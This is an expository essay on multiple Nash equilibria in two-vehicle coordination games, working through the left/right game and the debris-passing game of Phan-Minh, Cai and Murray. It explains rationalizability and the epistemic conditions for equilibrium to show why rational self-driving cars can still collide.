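# Multiple Nash equilibria in two-vehicle coordination games: why known utilities still leave the choice of action ambiguous

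## Actions, utilities and equilibrium in a game between two vehicles

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Drivers often make such decisions. When a driver merges in front of a lorry or pulls out around a parked van, the result depends on what the other driver does in the same few seconds, and the other driver faces the same dependence. Engineers who design self-driving vehicles have used game theory to try to compute what a vehicle should do in these encounters.

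A game between two vehicles can have two solutions, both stable and efficient, and the theory's basic definitions do not determine which one the vehicles should follow. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) describes such a case, in which one car must decide whether to pass some debris while another car approaches. Each car knows exactly how the other ranks the outcomes, but what either should do is still ambiguous. A simpler encounter is enough to introduce the concepts behind this result.

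### The left/right game

Two cars approach each other on a narrow, unmarked road in a place with no rule about which side to drive on. Each car can keep to its own left or its own right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up on the same strip of road and collide.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
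| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this payoff table, car A's choice determines the row and car B's choice determines the column. The first number in each cell is car A's payoff and the second is car B's. For example, if A keeps left and B keeps right, both cars get 0, as shown in the top right cell.

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a game of this kind by its players (here the two cars), a set of actions for each player (keeping left and keeping right), and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each combination leads to an outcome, so this game has four. A utility is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Whether keeping left is good for car A therefore depends on what car B does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) has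 a game with the same numbers and calls it a pure coordination game, because the players want to match each other and do not care which action they match on.

The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that each car commits to an action before it knows what the other has chosen. Car A's software may settle on a side two seconds before car B's does, and the table still describes the situation as long as B has not detected A's choice. The second assumption is that the players are rational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a rational player can rank outcomes, can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks the action that yields the best outcome given what the others do. This does not require conscious thought, so a planning program that scores its options and takes the one with the highest score can be rational in this sense.

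### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is an action that is at least as good for them as any alternative, given what the other player does. If car B keeps right, car A gets 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left, so A's best response is to keep right. If B keeps left, A's best response is to keep left. Likewise, B's best response is to keep to the same side as A.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player would gain by switching alone. Both cars keeping left is an equilibrium, because a car that switches alone lowers its utility from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two mismatched pairs are not, because either car could raise its utility from 0 to 1 by switching alone. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither car randomizes. Both are strict, meaning that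 a car that switches alone does worse.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for one player and no worse for the other. Both safe passes are efficient because neither car can get more than 1 anywhere in the table, while the collisions are inefficient. Efficiency and equilibrium are separate properties, though they coincide in these four cells.

In a third equilibrium, the cars choose at random. Suppose car B keeps right with probability *q*. Car A then gets *q* on average by keeping right and 1 − *q* by keeping left. These are equal when *q* is one half, so A does as well by tossing a coin as by choosing either side. If both cars toss coins, each is responding optimally to the other. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players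 may randomise.

The mixed equilibrium is bad advice for a car. The two coins disagree half the time, so half the encounters end in a collision, and each car's average utility is one half, compared with 1 in either of the other equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is also not strict. As Osborne points out, a player in such an equilibrium has no reason to keep to its probabilities, since any other mixture of the same actions would do equally well.

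### What the numbers mean

So far, only the order of the entries in the table has mattered, except in the calculation with coins. Utilities that represent only the order of outcomes are called ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 represent it just as well. Ordinal utilities are enough to find best responses to a definite action, find the equilibria in which neither vehicle randomises, and check strictness and efficiency, because these tasks only require comparing one outcome with another.

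Cardinal utilities also carry the relative size of the differences, and a car needs them as soon as it has to weigh one chance against another. The original left/right table cannot show this, because it has only two levels, safe and not safe, and any higher number paired with any lower one leads to the same choices. So add a small wrinkle. Both cars have their better sensors on the left flank, and they can pass a little faster when the oncoming car goes by on that side, which happens when both keep right. Here is one way to write the new ranking down:

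| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

And here is another:

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **Car A keeps right** | −100, −100 | 2, 2 |

Both tables rank the fast pass first, the slow pass second and the collision last, so they are identical as ordinal descriptions and have the same two strict equilibria. Both keeping left is still an equilibrium, although it is no longer efficient. Suppose car A thinks that B will keep right with probability 0.4. In the first table, keeping right gives A an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and keeping left gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so A should keep right. In the second, keeping right gives 0.8 − 60 = −59.2 and keeping left gives 0.6 − 40 = −39.4, so A should keep left, even though its ranking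 of the outcomes and its belief about B are the same.

The mixed equilibrium also changes, with each car keeping right with probability one third in the first table and just under one half in the second. The better side gets the smaller probability because, in a mixed equilibrium, each car's probabilities have to leave the other car indifferent between left and right. A lower chance of a right-hand pass therefore has to offset its extra value.

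The usual way to judge which of these tables is right is to look at choices between gambles. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utilities than just how it ranks the outcomes, and John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In the first table, a certain slow pass is worth exactly as much as a coin toss between a fast pass and a collision, and no reasonable designer would want a car with those preferences. In the second table, the −100 for a collision means the car would take the gamble only if the chance of a collision were below about 1 per cent, which is still reckless.

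Phan-Minh and colleagues derive a self-driving car's preferences from a specification, which is a ranked list of rules. In one example, safety ranks first, avoiding deadlock second and lawfulness third. The car predicts which rules each action would satisfy and compares the actions on the highest-ranked rule first, using lower rules only to break ties. A stuck car may therefore break the law to get moving if it can do so safely, but lawfulness can't compensate for a collision. When several rules share a rank, the car compares how many of them each action satisfies. In the left/right game, a safe pass satisfies the safety rule and a collision breaks it, so both passes rank above both collisions, as in the original table. The method can also produce numbers by writing 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a broken one, then reading the result as a binary number, so that 110 becomes 6 and 111 becomes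 7. These numbers are ordinal, and the list of rules doesn't specify how large a risk of collision the car should accept for the sake of a lawful pass.

### Known utilities and common knowledge

Car A knows car B's utilities if it can fill in B's half of the table correctly. If B can do the same for A, the table is mutual knowledge, meaning that both cars know it. But A may still be unsure whether B knows A's half, and so unsure how B will reason. The table is common knowledge if both cars know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, which leaves neither car unsure of what the other knows about the table.

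The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the difference between what everybody knows and what is common knowledge with a class of students who have each learned privately that their teacher will be late. Each student may think that nobody else knows. When one says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but everybody now knows that everybody knows. According to the encyclopedia's article *Game Theory*, standard game theory assumes that the structure of the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge.

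This assumption is optimistic for real vehicles. No finite mind or machine can work through infinitely many levels of knowledge. David Lewis, the philosopher who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, argued that nobody has to, because a sufficiently public fact gives everyone *reason* to believe each further level. The practical obstacles are harder to answer. Rival manufacturers have little reason to publish their cars' preferences, and human drivers have no specification. Phan-Minh and colleagues get well-defined utilities only by assuming that each car follows a single specification, which, they note, amounts to assuming that no human is driving. For traffic in general, they assume only that other drivers put safety first and rank the law somewhere below it.

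Two cars with good specifications can also fail to coordinate because they perceive the situation differently. In another example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars approach an intersection while the light is yellow. One car wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red, assumes that the other predicts the same, and concludes that both should slow down. The other correctly predicts that there is time for both to cross, assumes that the first car knows this too, and drives on. They collide because they reasoned from different tables, although each reasoned correctly from its own.

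The assumption is still useful because it isolates a different problem. If the cars cannot tell what to do even when the table and their rationality are common knowledge, then better sensors and published specifications alone will not be enough.

Even if both players in the left/right game know the actions, outcomes and utilities, neither knows what the other will do, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty. The definition of equilibrium is of limited help here, because an equilibrium is a pair of actions and each player controls only one of them. Osborne motivates the concept by imagining large populations who play the same game repeatedly until everyone has learned what to expect from the others. Two cars that meet once on an unmarked road have no such experience to draw on.

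Nash was aware of the gap and called a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a player can replace its strategy in one equilibrium with its strategy from another and the result is always an equilibrium. One of the games he labelled "unsolvable" is the left/right game with a harsher penalty, in which each player gets 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Both cars keeping left is a good equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but the cars crash if one follows the first and the other follows the second. The utilities alone therefore do not determine which side each car should choose.

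## The debris game and its two efficient equilibria

The cars in the left/right game have no conflict of interest, since each gets the same utility from either side. Encounters on real roads usually involve some conflict, because one vehicle has to give something up so that the other can get ahead. In the debris game, the cars still need to coordinate, but they prefer different ways of doing it.

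A car, Player Y, comes upon debris on its side of a two-way road. It can Stay, or it can Pass by illegally driving round the debris through the oncoming lane. Another car, Player X, is approaching in that lane. X can Move, keeping its present speed and advancing one step, or Accelerate and advance two. If Y passes, it gets round the debris safely if X moves, but the cars collide if X accelerates. If Y stays, X can drive by at either speed. As in the left/right game, each car commits to an action before knowing the other's choice.

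### From rules to choices

Phan-Minh and colleagues devised the game to try out a broader proposal. They argue that nobody can guarantee how one car will fare in traffic without assuming something about the other cars, so they give each car an assume-guarantee profile. The profile combines a guarantee about how the car will behave with an assumption about how other cars will behave, and the guarantee binds only while the assumption holds.

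They offer five axioms as an example of what a regulator might require. A car may assume that others will not make a collision inevitable, and that they will obey the law often but not always. It must never take an action that makes a collision inevitable, and it must obey the law unless doing so leads to an inevitable collision. It may also break the law to get out of a deadlock, if it can do so safely. This last axiom permits Y's passing manoeuvre. Manufacturers would be free to decide the rest of the car's behaviour.

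The guarantee is a single specification, and the assumption is a set of specifications that other cars might have. A group of cars is compatible when each car's specification belongs to the set that every other car assumes. X and Y are compatible because both put avoiding a collision first and include lawfulness, which is all the basic assumption requires.

To choose an action based on its specification, a car needs predictions of which rules each action would satisfy. Phan-Minh and colleagues assume that it can consult an oracle, an idealised system that makes these predictions from the current state of the road. In the simplest case, the prediction for each rule is yes or no. Such predictions are extremely hard to compute for real traffic, and the proposal relies on future technology to approximate them well enough. In the debris game, the oracle is competent and gives both cars the same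 predictions, so the trouble cannot come from faulty perception, which was the cause at the yellow light.

The rules also need an order. A designer may be sure that safety outranks both comfort and courtesy, yet have no view on comfort against courtesy. This incomplete ranking is called a partial order, and on its own it can leave a car unable to compare a smooth but rude manoeuvre with a rough but polite one. Phan-Minh and colleagues avoid this by requiring every chain of rules from the top of the ranking to the bottom to have the same length, so that the rules fall into clear levels. They call a finite set of rules ordered in this way a specification structure. If one branch of the ranking had three rules and another had two, there would be no impartial way to assign the two rules to the three levels.

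The last component is an evaluator, a function W that turns the rank-by-rank comparison into scores. W counts the satisfied rules on each level and lists the counts from the top level down. In one example, an action that satisfies safety, no deadlock and fuel efficiency, one rule on each of three levels, scores [1, 1, 1]. An alternative that satisfies safety, comfort and courtesy scores [1, 0, 2], because comfort and courtesy are both on the bottom level. Each action satisfies three rules, but the first wins because it satisfies a rule on the middle level and the alternative satisfies none there.

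W may look like one scoring method among many, but Phan-Minh and colleagues proved that any method meeting five conditions puts the actions in the same order:

- An action that satisfies no rules comes last.
- Rules of equal value cancel out when one appears on each side of a comparison.
- When two actions have no rules of equal value in common, the one that satisfies the most valuable rule wins.
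- The method respects the designer's ranking.
- It does not favour one of two unranked rules unless the rest of the ranking gives a reason to.

Ties can still occur. Phan-Minh and colleagues welcome them, because each new rule doubles the number of possible combinations of rules, and no manufacturer could sensibly rank them all without ties.

### The payoff table

In the debris game, each car has three rules, with one rule on each level. Both cars put "no collision" first, but they disagree about the other two:

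| Level | Player X | Player Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | No collision | No collision |
| **Middle** | Lawfulness | Performance |
| **Bottom** | Performance | Lawfulness |

"Performance" here means making good progress. The same labels appear on a project poster by Phan-Minh and colleagues, including Karena Cai, and in Cai's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design* (2021). Cai explains that the specifications differ because the cars presumably come from different manufacturers.

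If Y stays, it avoids a collision and obeys the law but makes no progress, so it scores (1, 0, 1) whatever X does. If Y passes while X keeps its speed, Y avoids a collision and makes progress but breaks the law, so it scores (1, 1, 0). If X keeps its speed, it is safe and lawful, but this does not count as performance, so it scores (1, 1, 0) whatever Y does. If X accelerates past a waiting Y, it satisfies all three of its rules and scores (1, 1, 1).

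If X accelerates and Y passes, both score (0, 0, 0). X fails on lawfulness here even though accelerating was lawful when Y stayed. Phan-Minh and colleagues' definition of a rule allows this, because breaking one rule can mean breaking others, as when an unsafe manoeuvre is also uncomfortable, although satisfying one rule never implies satisfying another. The extra zeros do not affect the game, because a car's scores on lower levels cannot make up for failing the top one.

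Phan-Minh and colleagues convert the scores into single numbers and obtain the following table, with X's payoff first in each cell:

| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X moves** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each car's utilities can be compared only with that car's other utilities, so the two 6s in the top right cell do not mean that the outcome is equally good for both cars. X's 6 represents a safe and lawful drive without the desired progress, and Y's represents safe progress made by breaking the law.

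The table also converts the binary number 101 to 3 instead of 5. The same error appears in the tables for the yellow-light example, and is reprinted by both Cai and Phan-Minh (2021), the latter in his own doctoral thesis, *Contract-based Design*. The mistake is harmless because the payoffs are ordinal. Y's scores rank passing safely above staying and staying above a crash, and any number between 0 and 6 for staying preserves that order.

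The slip would matter if Y calculated averages. Suppose Y thinks that X will keep its speed with probability 0.6. Passing is then worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on average, which is more than the published 3 but less than the corrected 5, so Y would pass with the first number and stay with the second. Neither answer is reliable, because the rules don't specify how much worse a crash is than a delay. The equilibrium in which the cars choose at random also changes with the number, because it too depends on averages.

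Even the correct binary conversion works only when each level has a single rule. The scores [1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 2] would both convert to 6, although W ranks the first above the second.

### Checking the four outcomes

To find the equilibria, take each outcome in turn and ask what each car would get if it alone switched to its other action.

| Outcome | Payoffs | If X switches | If Y switches | Equilibrium? | Efficient? |
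|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move/Stay** | 6, 3 | X rises to 7 | Y rises to 6 | No | No |
| **Move/Pass** | 6, 6 | X falls to 0 | Y falls to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Accelerate/Stay** | 7, 3 | X falls to 6 | Y falls to 0 | Yes | Yes |
| **Accelerate/Pass** | 0, 0 | X rises to 6 | Y rises to 3 | No | No |

Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay are both strict equilibria. Replacing each 3 with a 5 would not change any of the comparisons.

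Both equilibria are also efficient. From Move/Pass, only a switch to Accelerate/Stay raises X's payoff, and it lowers Y's from 6 to 3. Switching back raises Y's payoff but lowers X's from 7 to 6. X therefore does better in the equilibrium where Y waits while X speeds past, and Y does better in the one where X keeps its speed so that Y can get round the debris.

Move/Stay is the cautious outcome, in which nobody crashes or breaks the law. But Y waits behind the debris even though X drives slowly enough for Y to pass, so neither car benefits from the other's caution. Both equilibria Pareto-dominate Move/Stay, meaning that each makes one car better off and neither worse off. Move/Pass leaves X at 6 and raises Y from 3 to 6, while Accelerate/Stay leaves Y at 3 and raises X from 6 to 7. Move/Stay is also unstable, because either car would gain by switching if the other did not.

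The collision is the worst outcome for both cars, and it is hard to say which would be at fault. Phan-Minh and colleagues call an action blameworthy when a car breaks its own guarantee, thereby violates another car's assumptions, and causes an unwanted result. On a literal reading of the axioms, neither car has clearly done this. X can accelerate safely if Y stays, and Y can pass safely if X keeps its speed, so neither action alone makes a collision inevitable.

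### What the ambiguity depends on

The game has two equilibria partly because Y ranks performance above lawfulness. If Y's manufacturer had chosen the opposite order, as X's did, staying would score (1, 1, 0) and passing would score (1, 0, 1) at best. Y would stay whatever X did, so X would accelerate, and Accelerate/Stay would be the only equilibrium.

With this fix, a car would also wait behind the debris on an empty road for as long as going round it was illegal. The axiom about deadlocks is meant to prevent such waiting, so at least some of the ambiguity comes from a feature the designers wanted.

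The order of X's lower two rules, by contrast, makes no difference. If X put performance above lawfulness, keeping its speed would score (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0), which is still worse than accelerating past a waiting car and better than a crash. It does matter that X satisfies its performance rule only by accelerating. Because the rules are all-or-nothing, keeping a good speed fails this rule just as standing still does.

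Suppose instead that X only needed to keep its speed. X would then score (1, 1, 1) by moving, whatever Y did, and would gain nothing by accelerating. Accelerate/Stay would still be an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because X could switch to moving without gain or loss. It would also no longer be efficient, since Move/Pass would be just as good for X and better for Y.

So the ambiguity arises when each car can gain from the bold action and ranks that gain highly enough to choose the action whenever the other car is cautious. Putting safety first does not automatically create the ambiguity.

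### How the game compares with better-known ones

Game theorists have studied a handful of two-player games so often that the games have names, and several of them resemble the debris game. To make the comparison easier, here is the debris game again with each car's outcomes renumbered from 0 for the worst to 2 for the best:

| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X moves** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **X accelerates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

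Each car now has a cautious action, which always gives it a payoff of 1, and a bold action, which gives it 2 if the other car is cautious and 0 if the other is bold. The cars have different specifications and are doing different things on the road, but their payoffs are ordered in the same way.

The left/right game is a pure coordination game, in which each car gets 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. It differs from the debris game mainly in that neither car prefers one equilibrium to the other. The cars also have to do the same thing, while in the debris game one has to be bold and the other cautious, but this second difference depends on how we label the actions. If the road runs from east to west and both cars keep to their own left, one is on the north side and the other is on the south side, so in compass terms they are doing opposite things.

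The battle of the sexes is named after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, but he prefers a prize fight and she prefers the ballet. The left/right game becomes a battle of the sexes if car A has its better sensors on the left flank and car B has them on the right. A then prefers that both keep right, so that the oncoming car passes on its left, and B prefers that both keep left.

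| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

As in the debris game, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Here, though, neither has a safe option, because a car can end in a collision whether it keeps left or right. In the debris game, X can rule out a collision by keeping its speed, and Y can rule one out by staying.

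In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Each most wants to drive on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both.

| | Driver B swerves | Driver B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Driver A drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is the standard game closest to the debris game. In both, one player has to be bold and the other cautious in equilibrium. Two bold players crash, and two cautious players are safe, but each would have done better by being bold. The games differ in the cautious player's payoff. In chicken, a driver who swerves gets 2 if the other driver also swerves but only 1 if the other drives on, because being the only one to swerve is humiliating. In the debris game, a cautious car gets 1 in either case, so X loses nothing when Y passes and Y loses nothing when X accelerates.

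When both drivers swerve in chicken, the outcome is efficient, since neither could do better without the other doing worse, and they might reasonably call it a compromise. Mutual caution in the debris game is inefficient, because one of the cars could have got more without leaving the other worse off.

The debris game has the payoff pattern that biologists and social scientists call the two-player volunteer's dilemma. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) describes two animals that each notice a predator and must decide separately whether to raise the alarm. An animal that calls loses *c*. If neither calls, each loses *a*, which is larger than *c*.

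| | Animal B calls | Animal B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal A calls** | 1 − *c*, 1 − *c* | 1 − *c*, 1 |
| **Animal A stays silent** | 1, 1 − *c* | 1 − *a*, 1 − *a* |

An animal that calls gets 1 − *c* whatever the other does, just as a cautious car always gets the same payoff. An animal that stays silent, like a bold car, gets the best payoff if the other calls and the worst if neither does. Archetti treats this game as equivalent to chicken, which is fair as far as the equilibria go. He also notes that the equilibria in which only one animal calls require coordination, since the animals would have to settle in advance who will call and when.

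A stricter definition of chicken requires a cautious player to prefer that the other be cautious too. The debris game is a borderline case under this definition, but adding one rule to each car's specification makes it meet the definition. This is a comfort rule on a new bottom level, which a car breaks when the other does something bold nearby. X then prefers that Y stay out of its lane, and Y prefers that X not rush past.

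Now suppose instead that the new rule is courtesy, which a car satisfies by letting the other get ahead. If X keeps its speed, X prefers that Y use the gap, and if Y stays, Y prefers that X accelerate. Both cars now prefer either equilibrium to mutual caution, as the players in the battle of the sexes prefer either shared evening to an evening apart.

Neither of the new rules removes an equilibrium. A rule on the bottom level can only break ties, and in a strict equilibrium neither car is indifferent between its two actions. To remove an equilibrium, a designer would need a rule that ranks high enough to override a car's interest in making progress, and the car would then follow that rule in all its other encounters.

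In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag by working together, or each can catch a hare alone. A stag is better, but a hunter who goes after one alone catches nothing.

| | Hunter B hunts stag | Hunter B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunter A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, hunting hare is much like the cautious actions in the debris game, with the same payoff whatever the other hunter does. But two cautious hunters are in equilibrium, because neither would gain by going after a stag alone, while two cautious cars are not in equilibrium. The hunters also agree that catching the stag is the better equilibrium, so their problem is a lack of confidence in each other. X and Y would want different equilibria even if they trusted each other completely.

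### What Phan-Minh and colleagues proposed

Phan-Minh and colleagues think the easiest way to resolve the ambiguity would be for the cars to tell each other which action they will take, or for all self-driving cars to share a convention for such situations. They also note that X can be certain of avoiding an accident by keeping its speed, and Y by staying, while a "greedy" action by either car risks a crash. This suggests to them that cars should be risk-averse where accidents are possible. If both cars follow that advice, however, they end up at Move/Stay, which is safe but worse than either equilibrium. Phan-Minh and colleagues do not work out these ideas in detail, and they leave a more systematic way of handling multiple equilibria to future work.

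Both doctoral theses return to the problem, and Phan-Minh's adds the option of refining the specifications with new rules so that the cars' best actions lead to one of the two equilibria. He also uses the game to distinguish compatibility from a stronger property he calls completeness. A group of specifications is complete if, given perfect sensors, every car can always take the best action under its own specification without compromising safety or preventing any car from eventually reaching its goal. X and Y have compatible specifications and accurate predictions, but their specifications are not complete.

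Cai concludes that when there are multiple equilibria, cars that choose their actions by specifications alone cannot coordinate safely. The group's later protocol, *Rules of the Road* (2020), therefore uses a car's specification only to determine which action the car intends to take, and uses additional rules to determine whether it may take that action.

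## Why rational vehicles that know each other's utilities can still collide

Cai's conclusion that cars cannot coordinate safely by specifications alone may seem surprising. If two cars know everything about each other's preferences and both reason perfectly, it is natural to think that they could work out what to do. The argument that they cannot has four steps:

1. Each vehicle takes an action that is a best response to what it expects the other to do.
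2. The utilities are common knowledge, and so is the fact that both vehicles are rational in the sense of step 1.
3. These facts do not fix what either vehicle expects.
4. Therefore they do not fix what either vehicle does.

The expectation in step 1 can be a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance that the other car will stay. Most of the dispute is about step 3. Step 4 also does not quite follow from step 3, because a car with an action that is best whatever the other does can ignore its expectations. Neither car in the debris game has such an action.

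Step 3 is easy to overlook because a large branch of game theory leaves it out. In Bayesian games, players are uncertain about one another's payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on epistemic game theory, this is by convention their only source of uncertainty, so a player who learns the others' payoffs also becomes certain about their rational choices. In the debris game, however, a car can know all the payoffs and still not know what the other car will do.

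### How all four outcomes can be rational

Each action in the debris game is a best response to one of the other car's actions. X does best to move if Y passes and to accelerate if Y stays, while Y does best to pass if X moves and to stay if X accelerates.

So knowing that X is rational doesn't let Y rule out either of X's actions. But Y also knows that X knows that Y is rational, and so on, and this further knowledge might rule one out. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how much such knowledge can rule out.

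Bernheim assumes that each player treats the other's choice as uncertain and maximises expected utility, using probabilities that fit everything the player knows. He also assumes that this is common knowledge. An action is then rationalizable if it is a best response to something the other player might do, which is itself a best response to something the other player might expect the first player to do, and so on without end.

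Repeated elimination finds the rationalizable actions. Each round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other player's remaining actions, and the process stops when a round removes nothing. In the debris game, the first round removes nothing, so all four actions and all four outcomes, including the crash, are rationalizable.

The procedure does settle some games, such as the variant in which Y ranks lawfulness above performance. The first round eliminates passing for Y, because Y prefers to stay whatever X does. The second eliminates moving for X, because X does better by accelerating past a car that is sure to stay. Only Accelerate/Stay is left, and X can predict it from Y's utilities and rationality alone. Step 3 is therefore a claim about games like the debris game and is false of some others.

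In the original game, Y's reasoning runs in a circle. "I pass if I expect you to keep your speed, which you do if you expect me to pass, which you do if you think I expect you to keep your speed." An equally good circle leads to staying:

| | If Y passes | If Y stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Y expects X to** | move | accelerate |
| **Y thinks X expects Y to** | pass | stay |
| **Y thinks X thinks Y expects X to** | move | accelerate |

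Each step down either column is rational, but rationality gives Y no reason to start in one column instead of the other. Bernheim also considers players who check only a limited number of levels. More computing power would not help in this game, because a car that checks three levels is left with the same two actions as one that checks three million.

The cars crash if Y follows the reasoning in the left column and passes while X follows the reasoning in the right column and accelerates. Each car is wrong about what the other will do and what it expects. But both are right about the utilities and about each other's rationality, and neither has made a mistake in its reasoning.

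Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, suggests two explanations for such mismatches in the battle of the sexes, where every pair of actions is rationalizable. Each player may have hoped for their own favourite equilibrium, or each may have feared that the other's would prevail. In the debris game, the cars crash if both are hopeful and end up at Move/Stay if both are fearful. Hammond concludes that an equilibrium is plausible when the players have a good reason to share the expectations behind it, and is otherwise no more plausible than any other rationalizable outcome.

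These chains use definite expectations, which Bernheim admits are unrealistic, but they require only ordinal utilities. The problem remains when the vehicles use probabilities instead. With the published payoffs, X does best by accelerating whenever it estimates the chance that Y will pass at below one in seven.

Pearce proposes a stronger test for players who are known to be "cautious" as well as rational. As Hammond explains the term, a cautious player never completely rules out an action that the other player could rationally take. Suppose X thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Y will pass. Accelerating is then worth 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 to X, compared with 6 for moving. If Y thinks there is the same chance that X will accelerate, passing is worth 5.94 to Y, compared with 3 for staying. Accelerating and passing therefore both survive the test. If a crash were a thousand times worse, the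 chance would have to be smaller, but for any finite loss, some chance is small enough for both actions to survive.

The problem can also arise in games with only one equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example in which each player has four strategies, three of them rationalizable. When each car has only two actions, however, a single strict equilibrium determines what both cars should do, because one of them must have an action that is best whatever the other does.

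### Knowing what the other vehicle expects

The cars lack knowledge of each other's expectations. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that adding this knowledge leads to equilibrium. They use "conjecture" for the probabilities that one player assigns to the other's actions.

If each player is rational, knows its own utilities and knows what the other will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each responds optimally to what the other actually does. The crash is not an equilibrium, so cars that knew each other's actions would avoid it.

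Their main result for two players is that the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both sets of utilities, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

The debris game shows how the proof works. Suppose Y thinks X might accelerate. Y knows that X is rational, and also knows X's utilities and X's conjecture about Y, so accelerating must be a best response to that conjecture. The same is true of every other action Y considers possible for X. The same argument applies to X's conjecture about Y, so each conjecture contains only best responses to the other, as an equilibrium requires.

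Before the crash, Y expects X to move and X expects Y to stay. If Y knew that X expected it to stay, Y could work out that X would accelerate and could no longer expect X to move. The crash depends on at least one car not knowing what the other expects.

The theorem requires only that each player know the utilities, the other's rationality and the other's conjecture. None of this has to be common knowledge, so neither player needs to know that the other knows it. In the debris game, the cars have infinitely many levels of knowledge about utilities and rationality, but they still can't determine which action to choose because neither knows what the other expects.

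The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the conjectures will form. Aumann and Brandenburger note that for any equilibrium of a game, one can describe players who meet all the conditions and hold the matching conjectures. Two cars can therefore both expect Move/Pass or both expect Accelerate/Stay.

The conjectures can also form the mixed equilibrium, and the cars may then crash even though each knows what the other expects. With the published payoffs, the conjectures form this equilibrium if X thinks Y will pass with probability one seventh and Y thinks X will accelerate with probability one half. X then gets 6 on average from either action, and Y gets 3 from either. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret such probabilities as one player's uncertainty about the other, who makes a definite choice and need not randomize. So X may accelerate while Y passes, and the cars crash. To rule out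 a crash, the cars need to know each other's conjectures, and the conjectures need to be definite.

Aumann and Brandenburger admit that assuming players know what others think is a strong assumption, but they describe a case where it might hold. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. A self-driving car might likewise know that oncoming cars predict its behaviour from public data on what blocked cars usually do. But it would then be using data about past behaviour in addition to the utilities.

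### Whether rationality must name one solution

The game theorists Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players should not face this ambiguity. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* proposes criteria that select one equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, meaning any game in which the players cannot make binding agreements. On their view, a theory of rationality should explain what rational players expect from one another, so if the debris game seems ambiguous, the theory is incomplete.

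*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) quotes a passage in which Nash starts from the principle that a rational prediction should be unique. The players should also be able to use the prediction, and knowing it should not give any of them a reason to depart from it. Any theory that meets these demands must predict a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some player would gain by departing from the prediction.

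Van Damme also considers theories that may recommend several actions to each player. To avoid undermining itself, such a theory must recommend only actions that are best responses to some belief about the actions it recommends to the other player. In the debris game, exactly three theories pass this test. One recommends that X move and Y pass, another recommends that X accelerate and Y stay, and the third permits all four actions. The third theory is the set of rationalizable actions, which van Damme shows is the largest set that passes in any game. It gives a driver little guidance, but it is consistent. Excluding it requires demanding a unique answer, and the other two theories both meet that demand.

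In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, Harsanyi (1966) obtains a definite solution for every game from two classes of postulates, one for rational behaviour and another for rational expectations about other players. The postulates about expectations go beyond steps 1 and 2. One may call them part of rationality, but a car can respond optimally to what it expects without satisfying them.

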